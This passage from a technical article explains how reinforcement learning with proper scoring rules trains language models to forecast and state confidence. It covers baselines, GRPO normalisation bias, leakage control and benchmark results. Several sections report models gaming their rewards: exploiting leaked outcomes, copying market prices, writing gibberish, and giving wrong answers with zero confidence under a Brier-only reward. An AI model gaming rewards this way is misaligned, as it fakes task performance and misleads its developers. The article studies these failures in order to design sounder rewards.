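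The effect was probably tiny in the published simulations. Wang and Pfeiffer's advisers reached a squared error below 0.005, summed over two urns. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would normally produce a much larger error by itself, so their noise must have been much smaller. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the report at the mean would be 0.668.

Developers can therefore start with wide noise and narrow it during training. However, the update multiplies the score by $(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$, whose typical size is $1/\sigma$, so narrower noise amplifies any part of the score that does not depend on the sampled report. This makes a good baseline more important.

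### Which baselines are safe

Subtracting a baseline changes the average update by $-\mathbb{E}[B\,(h-\mu)/\sigma^2]\,x$. If $B$ is fixed before the adviser samples its report, it comes out of the expectation, and what remains is the average of $h - \mu$, which is zero. The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution. For any policy, including a language model,

$$\mathbb{E}[B\,\nabla\ln\pi] = B\sum_h \pi(h)\,\nabla\ln\pi(h) = B\,\nabla\sum_h\pi(h) = B\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

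because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

The baseline may even be random, as long as it is independent of the sampled report once the evidence is given, since the expectation of the product is then the product of the expectations. This has a useful consequence. When the report can't influence the outcome, the baseline is allowed to depend on the outcome. (When the report helps to decide which urn the decision-maker opens, a baseline that depends on the chosen urn needs separate treatment.)

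If the baseline depends on the report, $\mathbb{E}[B(h)\,\nabla\ln\pi]$ is the gradient of the expected baseline, by the same algebra that gave the gradient of the expected score. The adviser then learns to maximise $S - B$ instead of $S$.

It is easy to make this mistake with good intentions. A developer might want to judge each report against its own stated confidence, and subtract the score that the report would earn on average if it were correct, $q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$. The average advantage then becomes

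$$(p-q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For a posterior of 2/3, this is zero at the honest report and at 0.5. It is positive in between and peaks near 0.58. With little noise, the adviser would learn to report 0.58 after a red ball, even though the score itself is strictly proper.

Wang and Pfeiffer's advisers report in sequence, each starting from the previous adviser's report. If the developer used the next adviser's score as the baseline, an adviser could raise its advantage by giving its successor a misleading starting point.

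For a language model, the condition applies to each token separately. The baseline for a token may depend on everything the model wrote before it, including any reasoning, but not on that token or anything after it. For example, a baseline that depends on the final "67%" is invalid for the tokens in that number.

### Four baselines compared

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, call a running average of past rewards a popular baseline. It takes almost no computation, but it ignores the evidence available in each round. An adviser's expected logarithmic score is $-0.349$ after seeing three red balls and $-0.693$ with no evidence. Comparing both with the same average makes nearly every report look good in easy rounds and bad in hard ones, which adds noise to the gradient estimate but no bias.

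A learned value function removes that noise by predicting the expected reward from the evidence. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training language models, trains a second model to make this prediction. In a simple simulation, the second model can be a single number for each type of question, but for a language model it adds considerable computation.

Using the leave-one-out mean as the baseline avoids the need for the second model. The program samples several reports for the same question and compares each report's reward with the average reward of the others. This baseline is valid because the other reports are independent of the one being updated. Many programs include the report's own reward in the average, so one $n$th of that reward enters the baseline, where $n$ is the number of samples. *AlphaBet* proves that this only multiplies the average update by $1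 - 1/n$, without changing its direction. With four samples the factor is 3/4, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

When advisers report in sequence, Wang and Pfeiffer's reward for improvement already subtracts the previous report's score. That score serves as a valid baseline because the previous adviser reports before the current one samples anything.

| Baseline | Adjusts for the evidence | Adjusts for the outcome | What it requires |
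|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | no | no | one stored number |
| Learned value function | yes | no | a second model |
| Leave-one-out mean | yes | yes | several samples per question |
| Previous adviser's score | partly | yes | an earlier report on the same question |

The column on outcomes covers a source of noise that often gets too little attention. Suppose an adviser already reports correctly after one red ball. It scores $-0.405$ if the urn is good and $-1.099$ if the urn is bad, or $-0.637$ on average. A perfect value function subtracts $-0.637$, which leaves an advantage of about $+0.231$ or $-0.462$, depending almost entirely on whether the urn happens to be good or bad. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the standard deviation of a single update is then about 1.8. It falls to about 0.8 if the baseline is instead the average score for the outcome that occurred. The leave-one-out mean approaches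 this outcome-specific baseline as the number of samples grows, because all the samples share the same outcome.

### Why dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks properness

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, also samples several outputs for each prompt and subtracts their mean reward. It then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. This does little harm in mathematics, where each problem has a fixed answer, because the division gives some problems more weight than others but doesn't change which answer is best. When the outcome is a matter of chance, the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred, so the division gives the two possible outcomes the wrong relative weights.

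Two samples are enough to show this. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, the two sampled reports are 0.6 and 0.9, and the reward is the logarithmic score.

| | Report 0.6 | Report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | $-0.511$ | $-0.105$ |
| Score if it does not | $-0.916$ | $-2.303$ |
| Average score | $-0.673$ | $-0.984$ |
| Average advantage, mean subtracted | $+0.156$ | $-0.156$ |
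| Average advantage, also divided by standard deviation | $-0.2$ | $+0.2$ |

The report of 0.9 scores slightly higher than the other report if the event happens and much lower if it doesn't. This large penalty is what makes the logarithmic score proper. But with two samples, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring report an advantage of $+1$ and the lower-scoring one $-1$, whatever the margin. The report of 0.9 scores higher 60% of the time, so its average advantage is $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$, and training makes it more likely.

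With two samples, normalisation removes the size of the scores, so the Brier score, the spherical score and even absolute error would all give the same normalised advantages. *AlphaBet* makes a related point about groups of any size. If a developer multiplied every reward by ten whenever the event did not happen, the best report at a true probability of 0.6 would fall to 0.13. The normalised advantages would not change (ignoring the tiny constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero), so they can't distinguish a target of 0.6 from one of 0.13.

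A similar calculation works for larger groups whose reports lie close together. Over a short range, the score is nearly a straight line in the report. As the derivative of a proper score is $G''(q)(y-q)$, the line has slope $G''(q)(1-q)$ if the event happens and $-G''(q)\,q$ if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the rewards is the size of the slope times the standard deviation $s$ of the reports. Dividing by it cancels the slope and leaves only its sign, so the average advantage of a report $q_i$ in a group with mean $\bar q$ is

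$$p\,\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s} - (1-p)\,\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s} = (2p-1)\,\frac{q_i-\bar q}{s}.$$

This is the same advantage that absolute error would give, apart from the scale. So once the sampled reports are close together, group normalisation makes any smooth, strictly proper score act like absolute error, and the reports move towards 0 or 1.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, give a more general formula. Let $r(q,1)$ and $r(q,0)$ be the rewards of a report under the two outcomes, $m_1$ and $m_0$ their averages over the adviser's sampled reports, $s_1$ and $s_0$ the typical standard deviations within a group, and $\epsilon$ the tiny constant. The average normalised advantage is approximately

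$$\frac{p\,\bigl(r(q,1)-m_1\bigr)}{s_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(q,0)-m_0\bigr)}{s_0+\epsilon}.$$

Without the denominators, this would be the true advantage. With them, the adviser trains as if the true probability were

$$\tilde p = \frac{p/(s_1+\epsilon)}{p/(s_1+\epsilon) + (1-p)/(s_0+\epsilon)}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the adviser's reports cluster around 0.7. The rewards vary $0.7/0.3$ times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the target moves to 0.845. Once the reports cluster around 0.845, the target moves to 0.927, and it keeps rising as the reports follow it.

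Bereket and Leskovec traced the same process numerically for a true probability of 0.7. When the reports were spread evenly over the whole range, the normalised advantages were close to the true ones. The normalised advantages favoured overconfident reports when the policy concentrated around 0.7, and more strongly when it concentrated near 1. Training can therefore move towards calibrated reports at first and towards overconfident ones later. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar pattern of bias under the Brier score, and conjecture that all strictly proper scores lead to overconfidence. The straight-line argument supports this conjecture for yes/no events.

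### The damage in practice

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data. They divided 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random rate of "yes" answers and drew the answers at that rate. The adviser was a table of learnable numbers that chose one of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. The reward was the logarithmic score.

The second test used Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on results from a laboratory screen. The experimenters had used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. The model had to state the percentage probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test genes were absent from training.

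| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy | Calibration error, CRISPR data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| Leave-one-out mean | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

On the artificial data, training with standard GRPO ended with reports of 0.99 for every category whose true rate was above one half and 0.01 for every category below. The error of 0.239 is about what these reports should produce, because rates drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99.

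A developer who looked only at the accuracy columns could easily miss the problem, because exaggeration never moves a report across one half and so leaves accuracy unchanged. The reports did become less useful for ranking with normalisation. On the artificial data, the chance that a random "yes" question received a higher report than a random "no" question was 0.75 with normalisation and 0.82 without it. On the CRISPR data, the chance was 0.69 with normalisation and 0.72 without it.

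PPO and GRPO both limit how far one batch can change the policy, which also introduces bias in principle and might have caused the miscalibration. On the artificial data, Bereket and Leskovec varied this limit from loose to very tight and reused each batch for up to ten updates. The calibration error of the unnormalised methods never exceeded 0.008, while standard GRPO's stayed at 0.239.

In the CRISPR experiment, Bereket and Leskovec used the version of the model with the best validation reward for each of the three calibrated methods. For standard GRPO, they used the version from the same late point in training to see the longer-term trend, although its validation reward had started to fall early on. A developer who stopped at the peak would have got a better result than 0.292. Bereket and Leskovec also balanced the data so that half of the tested pairs had strong effects, which are rare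 in the original screen. A model calibrated on the balanced data would report probabilities that are much too high on the full screen.

### Distortion without overconfidence

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes and proves the formula for the shifted target in the limit of large groups. With true probabilities $p_k$ and reward standard deviations $s_k$, the adviser trains towards

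$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k/(s_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(s_j+\epsilon)}.$$

The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. If the likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, the target is sharper than the true distribution, which is the familiar overconfidence. But the likelier outcomes need not have smaller standard deviations. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampled reports vary most on the first outcome, so that its standard deviation is twice that of the others. The target becomes 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which is flatter than the true distribution and wrongly makes the second outcome the most likely.

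Even with two outcomes, the distortion can temporarily go the other way. If the true probability is 0.7 but the reports still cluster around 0.3, the target is 0.5. The reports move in the right direction, but towards a target that is too cautious, and the target rises as they do. The proposition therefore describes only the next step of training, not where training ends. It also assumes that all the reports in a group rest on the same evidence, which isn't true of a model that runs a different search each time.

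In *AlphaBet*'s own experiments, the division again led to overconfidence. *AlphaBet* trained the open language model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, with and without the division, using either the Brier score or the logarithmic score as the reward. It then measured the Brier score as a penalty summed over all the outcomes of a question. The untrained model's penalty was 0.731. On the same questions, training with the logarithmic reward raised the penalty to 0.779 with the division and lowered it to 0.687 without it. With the Brier reward, the penalty was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but part of this gap came from 121 invalid answers, out of 3,188, in the run with the division. On the forecasts that were valid in both runs, removing the division still significantly improved the scores, while the differences in accuracy were not significant.

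The remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2025 to solve a different problem, which is that the division weights questions by their difficulty. A developer who wants rewards on a common scale can divide by a number that doesn't depend on the current outcome, such as the standard deviation of the rewards in earlier batches. This multiplies both outcomes' contributions by the same constant, so the best report doesn't change.

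### When to avoid sampling altogether

When the program differentiates the logarithmic score directly, as it can in the urn problem with known outcomes, the update is $x\,(y-q)$. For a correct adviser after one red ball, this update has a standard deviation of 0.47. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the sampled update has a standard deviation of 0.8 with the better baseline and 1.8 with the value function. The number of rounds needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so sampling takes about three times as many rounds as the direct method with the better baseline and fifteen times as many with the value function. The direct method also adds no noise that could distort the final report, and it has no group to normalise.

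Sampling is still necessary when a language model writes out its reasoning or runs searches before it reports a probability, but the report itself does not always have to be sampled. If the model finishes by choosing one of 99 percentages, the training program can read the model's probability of choosing each one, calculate the exact expected score for that piece of reasoning, and use the sampled gradient only for the reasoning.

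Sampling is also necessary when the adviser's choice determines which outcome is observed. *Narrow Decision Models* discusses a reward designed for this case, which Anthony Maio uses in a small open model called eve-rlcd. The model gives each option $a$ a probability $q_a$, and the program samples one option from those probabilities. The reward is $y_a - q_a$, where $y_a$ is 1 if the sampled option is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct option with a probability of 0.2 therefore gets a reward of 0.8, and a wrong option with a probability of 0.7 gets $-0.7$.

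This doesn't look like a proper score, but the average update is

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_a q_a\,(y_a-q_a)\,\nabla\ln q_a &= \sum_a (y_a-q_a)\,\nabla q_a \\
&= -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\sum_a (q_a-y_a)^2,
\end{aligned}$$

which is half the gradient of the Brier reward. The first step works because the model samples option $a$ with probability $q_a$, and $q_a\,\nabla\ln q_a$ equals $\nabla q_a$. Options that the model rarely tries thus get rarer but proportionally larger updates, and the average comes out as if the program had known the correct answer every time.

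The derivation holds only if the program treats the $q_a$ in the reward as a plain number and does not differentiate it. Otherwise, training maximises the average reward, $\sum_a p_a q_a - \sum_a q_a^2$, where $p_a$ is the true probability, and the maximum lies halfway between the true probabilities and an even split. After one red ball, the adviser would then report 0.583 instead of 0.667. For the same reason, even a developer who differentiates correctly should choose among saved versions of the model by their Brier score, not their average reward. An honest adviser has an average reward of exactly zero, while one that reports 0.583 averages 0.014.

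## Training a language model to forecast events

Predicting whether a central bank will cut interest rates by March is harder than judging whether an urn is good, because the evidence is scattered over thousands of articles, the event happens at most once, and the answer arrives months later. To train an adviser on such events, developers usually take questions that already have answers and have the model forecast them using only what a forecaster could have known at some earlier date. Most of the practical difficulty is in reconstructing that information.

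### Collecting questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took about 10,000 settled yes/no contracts from Polymarket, a prediction market on which a share pays $1 if the event happens. They added 100,000 automatically generated questions. For each contract, they picked a random forecast date between the day it opened and its scheduled close. Some events settle a contract before its scheduled close, so a developer who copies this step has to discard dates that fall after the event.

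Many prediction-market questions have a nearly certain outcome, and the model learns little from them. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model to search for its own evidence, keeps only questions with at least $5,000 of trading, a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, and 7 to 90 days left to run. The price filter probably makes strong-looking evidence less reliable among the remaining questions than in general. For example, when the model's evidence supports a probability of 97%, the filter removes the question if the market price is also 97% but keeps it if the price is 85%. A model calibrated on the remaining questions may therefore be too cautious on others.

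### Keeping later information out

A strictly proper score does not prevent leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. The score is highest on average when the model reports the probability given everything it sees, so if the prompt contains a later news article that reveals the outcome, the best policy is to find it and report 0 or 1. A model trained this way does very well on a test that doesn't exclude leaks, but it has learned nothing useful about questions that are still open.

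Information about the outcome is easiest to keep out of the prompt. Turtel and colleagues cut off all context at midnight at the start of the forecast day, because their news service dates articles only to the day. Keeping the outcome out of the model's weights is harder, since the original training data may include it. *AlphaBet* deals with this by starting from GLM-4.5-Air, released on 28 July 2025, and using only forecast dates from August 2025 onwards.

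A model that can search the live web during training may find the answer to a question that has already resolved. *AlphaBet* searches a news archive that hides anything published after the forecast date. The blog post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes a more elaborate imitation of the internet, in which the model gets web pages from the Wayback Machine, searches old revisions of Wikipedia, and sees financial data only up to the forecast date. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) avoids the problem by using market questions that are still open when the model does its research. The outcome can't serve as an immediate reward, so another language model grades the research against a rubric during reinforcement learning.

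A market price from the forecast date contains no later information, but a model that can look it up can copy it. *Do Your Own Research* hides prices during training for this reason. The blog post reports that training a model to predict market prices quickly improved performance on heavily traded questions but transferred poorly to others. The post's tentative explanation is that the model learned to find other people's forecasts online, which are scarce for obscure questions.

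Training can also leak outcomes to the model. Turtel and colleagues trained the model on their questions only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it had already learned the outcomes and overfitted severely. They also ensured that every training question had resolved before the earliest test question. Otherwise a model could learn from one question who won a primary and use that result to answer an earlier-dated question about the same candidate.

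### Turning text into a reward

Turtel and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from examples written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. The 14-billion-parameter model receives a question and some headlines, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. A program extracts the probability and computes the negative Brier score as the reward. In the GRPO runs, the model answers each question four times, and the update compares the four rewards.

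When no probability could be extracted from the model's output, Turtel and colleagues gave it a reward of $-1$ in training, the worst that the Brier score allows. In testing, they gave it a penalty of 0.25, the same as for a report of 50%.

The training penalty for an unreadable answer must be at least as harsh as the expected reward for admitting complete ignorance with a report of 0.5. Under the Brier score, an honest report never has an expected reward below $-0.25$, so a calibrated adviser would gain nothing from an unreadable answer that earned $-0.25$. An overconfident adviser can average less than that on hard questions, so it could learn to omit the number instead of correcting it. Under the logarithmic score, a reward of $-0.25$ for an unreadable answer would be far too lenient. An honest report of 0.7 earns $-0.61$ on average, and the model would earn more by writing gibberish whenever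 the posterior lay between about 0.07 and 0.93.

A model can also write gibberish before a readable number, because the score doesn't depend on the reasoning. When Turtel and colleagues trained without further checks, some outputs switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke into fragments. They then deducted reward for stray foreign-language passages, random strings and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

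*AlphaBet* similarly deducts reward for malformed answers and for calls to tools that don't exist. It proves that these deductions leave the best forecasting policy unchanged, as long as some policy can forecast optimally and still pass every check. A check that penalised hesitant language would break this condition, since the model could pass more easily by reporting extreme probabilities.

The Brier score is the usual reward in this work. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares it with the logarithmic and spherical scores and with two less common scores, one most sensitive at low probabilities and the other near 50%. A developer who knows the decision-maker's thresholds could choose a score that is most sensitive near them.

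### Results on Polymarket

Turtel and colleagues first trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions with four update methods. Standard GRPO lowered the Brier penalty from 0.214 to 0.210, and GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation lowered it to 0.206. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, reached 0.205. ReMax, a policy-gradient method that in this version subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, did best at 0.197. It also ran at twice GRPO's learning rate, so its lead can't be attributed to the subtracted prediction alone.

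As expected, the division made forecasts too extreme. The model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for the model trained without the division. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model trained with standard GRPO generated reasoning that this was very unlikely, then gave it a probability of zero.

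An earlier version of the paper tests the models on about 3,300 later Polymarket questions, and the version published in November 2025 uses 1,265. These results, from the larger set, compare models trained on all 110,000 questions with the untrained model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and the market price at the time of each forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
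| Polymarket price | 0.162 | 0.043 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.193 | 0.042 |
| ReMax, single forecast | 0.195 | 0.044 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.197 | 0.050 |
| o1 | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Untrained 14B model | 0.214 | 0.118 |

The averaged forecasts were about as accurate as o1's (the difference of 0.003 is not significant) and clearly better calibrated. Their calibration error is practically equal to the market's, but the market's Brier penalty is 0.031 lower. The market therefore does better because its prices are more informative, separating the events that will happen more sharply from those that won't. Training on ten times as many questions didn't close that gap. It improved the score of a single ReMax forecast only from 0.197 to 0.195, which could be chance.

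The trading simulation is harder to interpret. For every test question, the program bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and paid an extra cent for fees. On the smaller test set, bets based on the ReMax forecasts made $52 on $433 of purchases. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The bets did no better than chance when market prices were close to 0% or 100%.

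A forecaster can have a worse Brier score than the market and still make money from it. Suppose the market price implies a probability of 0.5, the true probability is 0.6 and the model's forecast is 0.9. The forecast is much further from the true probability than the price is, but it is correctly above the price, and a share bought at 51 cents wins 60% of the time. Exaggeration costs little because the simulation buys one share however large the disagreement. The profit suggests that the model's forecasts reflected information missing from the market price, but it is weak evidence of calibration.

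### When the outcome is a single draw

Calibration improved in these experiments, but Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning on a proper score makes calibration worse in practice, and ask why. They use a language model with 7 billion parameters to estimate, at each play of an American football game, the probability that the team in possession will win. They compare its estimates with independent ones from the betting market.

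Part of their explanation is that the reward is noisy. The reward for each play uses the final result of the game, which is one draw from the probability that the model is supposed to estimate. With a sound policy gradient, this noise doesn't shift the average update, so it should average out over enough independent outcomes. But all the plays of one game share a result, so a thousand plays from ten games contain only ten outcomes. This probably makes football a harder case than thousands of separate questions.

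The other part concerns the reasoning. A policy gradient multiplies the advantage $A$ by the gradient of the log-probability of everything the model wrote:

$$g = A\left(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reasoning}}\nabla\ln\pi(o_t) \;+ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{report}}\nabla\ln\pi(o_t)\right),$$

where $o_t$ is the token at position $t$. If a weak team wins by a fluke, every token of a bad argument for that team becomes more likely. The reasoning may be hundreds of tokens long and the report only two or three. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary training rewrote the reasoning into incoherent arguments. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the same risk as reasoning that rationalises the outcome.

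To reduce the noise, Singh and colleagues replace the game's result with an empirical win rate $w$, the fraction of past games that teams won from a comparable situation. If $w$ is right on average, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-(q-w)^2\bigr] = -(q-p)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(w),$$

so the best report is still the true probability $p$. For a team with a 70% chance, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 0.46 around that chance, and a win rate over 100 independent games has one of 0.046.

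To keep the reward from changing the reasoning, they either have the model predict without reasoning or mask the gradient. The mask deletes the first sum from the formula, so that only the tokens of the report contribute to the update. This keeps the score proper for whatever reasoning the model has written. The protection may be incomplete because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the report, so an update meant to improve the reported probability can also change the reasoning.

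The 7B model trained on the win-rate reward alone matched the betting market's calibration when it predicted directly, and was better calibrated than a frontier model with no special training. By Brier score, however, the frontier model and a plain statistical table did as well as the trained model, and the market did slightly better than all three, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game. With the mask, the model kept producing reasoning that led to its forecast.

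The tie with the table is expected, because a model rewarded for matching the win rate in comparable situations learns that win rate and has no incentive to use information that the definition of "comparable" leaves out, such as an injury. The method also needs many comparable cases. Football provides them, but for a question about next year's election in a particular country, the developer gets only one outcome.

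### Training the search as well as the report

A gradient mask prevents training from improving anything that comes before the number. For many forecasts, the larger weakness is in the evidence the model starts from. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that Turtel and colleagues' model works from headlines that a program collected in advance, so training does not affect its ability to find information. The blog post reports that preparing summaries beforehand limited performance, which improved with more training and then leveled off at a point that depended on the summaries' length.

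*AlphaBet* also trains the model to search. On each forecast date, the model can search the archive, open articles and run short Python programs for calculations until it commits to a probability for every possible answer. It forecasts the same question again on later dates, when the archive contains more news. Each forecast gets its own Brier reward against the eventual outcome, so one resolved event provides several training examples. The training set has 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 event-date pairs. The update compares the rewards of several attempts at the same question on the same date, without dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards.

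The tests used events from March to May 2026. Forecast-Dojo has 230 events with 797 forecast dates. Assigning equal probability to every possible answer on this set gives a Brier penalty (summed over all answers) of 0.771. *AlphaBet* also took 343 events from FutureX, a separate benchmark.

| Model | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
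| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates, with notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 55.2% | 0.545 |
| Trained on several dates, no notebook | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with single-date training, it lowered the Brier penalty by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the question closed, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. Both versions had the same budget for each training step, but the multi-date version trained on nearly four times as many distinct situations. That variety alone may explain some of the gain.

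In *AlphaBet*, the model's memory is a notebook, a summary of beliefs and open questions that it writes after one forecast and reads before the next. The notebook didn't help, probably because the reward for each date goes only to that date's forecast, so the step that wrote a note gets no reward if the note proves useful three weeks later. The difference of 0.004 on Forecast-Dojo is far too small to show that notebooks do harm.

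*AlphaBet* tested whether training had improved the model's searches or its judgment by giving both the trained and untrained models the same two sets of articles, one collected by each model. With the same articles, the trained model's penalty was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. With the same reader, the trained model's articles lowered the penalty by 0.011 to 0.016, and this held for two outside models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training therefore improved the searches in a way that also helped other models, but roughly four fifths of the gain in this experiment came from better judgment. More than half of the gain from judgment remained when the models saw no articles, which suggests that much of what the model learned was a better sense of how often things happen.

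The market still forecasts much better than *AlphaBet*. On Forecast-Dojo, *AlphaBet*'s average logarithmic score was 0.399 below the market's, which means that it typically assigned about two thirds as much probability to the actual outcome as the market did. The untrained model typically assigned about half as much as the market.

### Written probabilities and decision tokens

All of these language models, except possibly the direct predictors, could state a probability in writing. A developer can also ask for only a "yes" or "no" and read the probability that the model assigned to that word, called the decision token. This method needs no parsing, and the program can differentiate the score directly. It works well when the model answers immediately but can fail badly when the model reasons first.

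*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 500 examples each of commonsense questions and content moderation. One version learned from the correct answers by supervised training, and the other used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results for the smallest model, with calibration error in percentage points.

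| Training | Commonsense accuracy | Calibration error | Moderation accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.9 | 82.2% | 16.2 |
| Supervised | 68.6% | 7.4 | 83.7% | 3.5 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 73.7% | 24.4 | 87.8% | 12.2 |

The modest drop in calibration error in the last row comes from higher accuracy, since the model's confidence did not change. A model that is always certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and on moderation the GRPO model was wrong 12.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 12.2.

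Yaldiz and colleagues traced the problem to the untrained models. They sampled 64 answers to each training question, and in 95% to nearly 100% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was correct. Once a model has written "so this message is unsafe", the next word is almost certain. The uncertainty is in which argument the model writes, and the decision token only repeats the conclusion. Reinforcement learning therefore had hardly any better-calibrated outputs to favour.

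The proposed remedy adds an objective that directly adjusts the probability of the decision token. It cut calibration error by up to 9 points and kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary GRPO. If 9 points was the largest cut in any test, the smallest model's calibration error on the commonsense questions stayed above 15 points, about twice the error with supervised training. But the supervised models answered without reasoning first, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning.

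A written probability avoids this problem because a model may write 60% on one attempt and 75% on the next after the same reasoning, so the score can favour the better number. But sampling the number adds noise to the gradient. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by reserving two special tokens for confidence and reading the confidence from their relative probability. Its experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answers, but it seems developers could also use the method for events.

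### AI and human forecasters

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, ranked its professional forecasters above every AI system and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench questions. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

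Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups' scores are statistically indistinguishable. Either group could still be more accurate. The writer, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares the tournament results to exhibition matches and doesn't take them as proof that the groups are equal.

The results are also weak evidence about scoring-rule training, because the winning systems combine models from several companies and give them specialised data, and nobody has published how much reinforcement learning contributes. At least one leading company, the startup Mantic, does use reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes Mantic's system, in which research agents gather the evidence and a separate model turns it into a probability distribution. *FutureWorld* reports that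 training a 120-billion-parameter model for this task, with a Brier reward on about 10,000 past questions, notably improved performance on a Metaculus benchmark.

For an adviser, the more important gap is between ordinary and conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what a given result would do to the stock market, and the experts interviewed still expected them to trail the top humans on these. Someone choosing between two treatments needs a conditional forecast for each, but will see the outcome of only the one chosen.

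## Training a model to answer and state its confidence

When a model answers a question and then states its confidence, that confidence is scored against whether its own answer is right. Because the model chooses the answer, it has much more control over its score than a forecaster who predicts whether a central bank will cut interest rates and can't change the outcome.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. Under the Brier score alone, giving that answer with a confidence of 0.6 earns $-0.6 \times 0.16 - 0.4 \times 0.36 = -0.24$ on average. If the model instead gives an answer it knows is wrong, such as "banana", with a confidence of 0, it earns 0, the highest possible Brier reward.

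The score is still strictly proper, since the best confidence to report for either answer is its true chance $p$ of being right. But the expected reward for reporting $p$ is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0 only when $p$ is 0 or 1, and a model can guarantee a wrong answer far more easily than a right one.

Damani and colleagues took a model that they had already trained to answer accurately and continued its training with the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect.

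### RLCR

Their remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds a reward for being right. With $a = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

For a given answer, the added term doesn't depend on $q$, so the best confidence is still the true probability $p$. The expected reward at that confidence is

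$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

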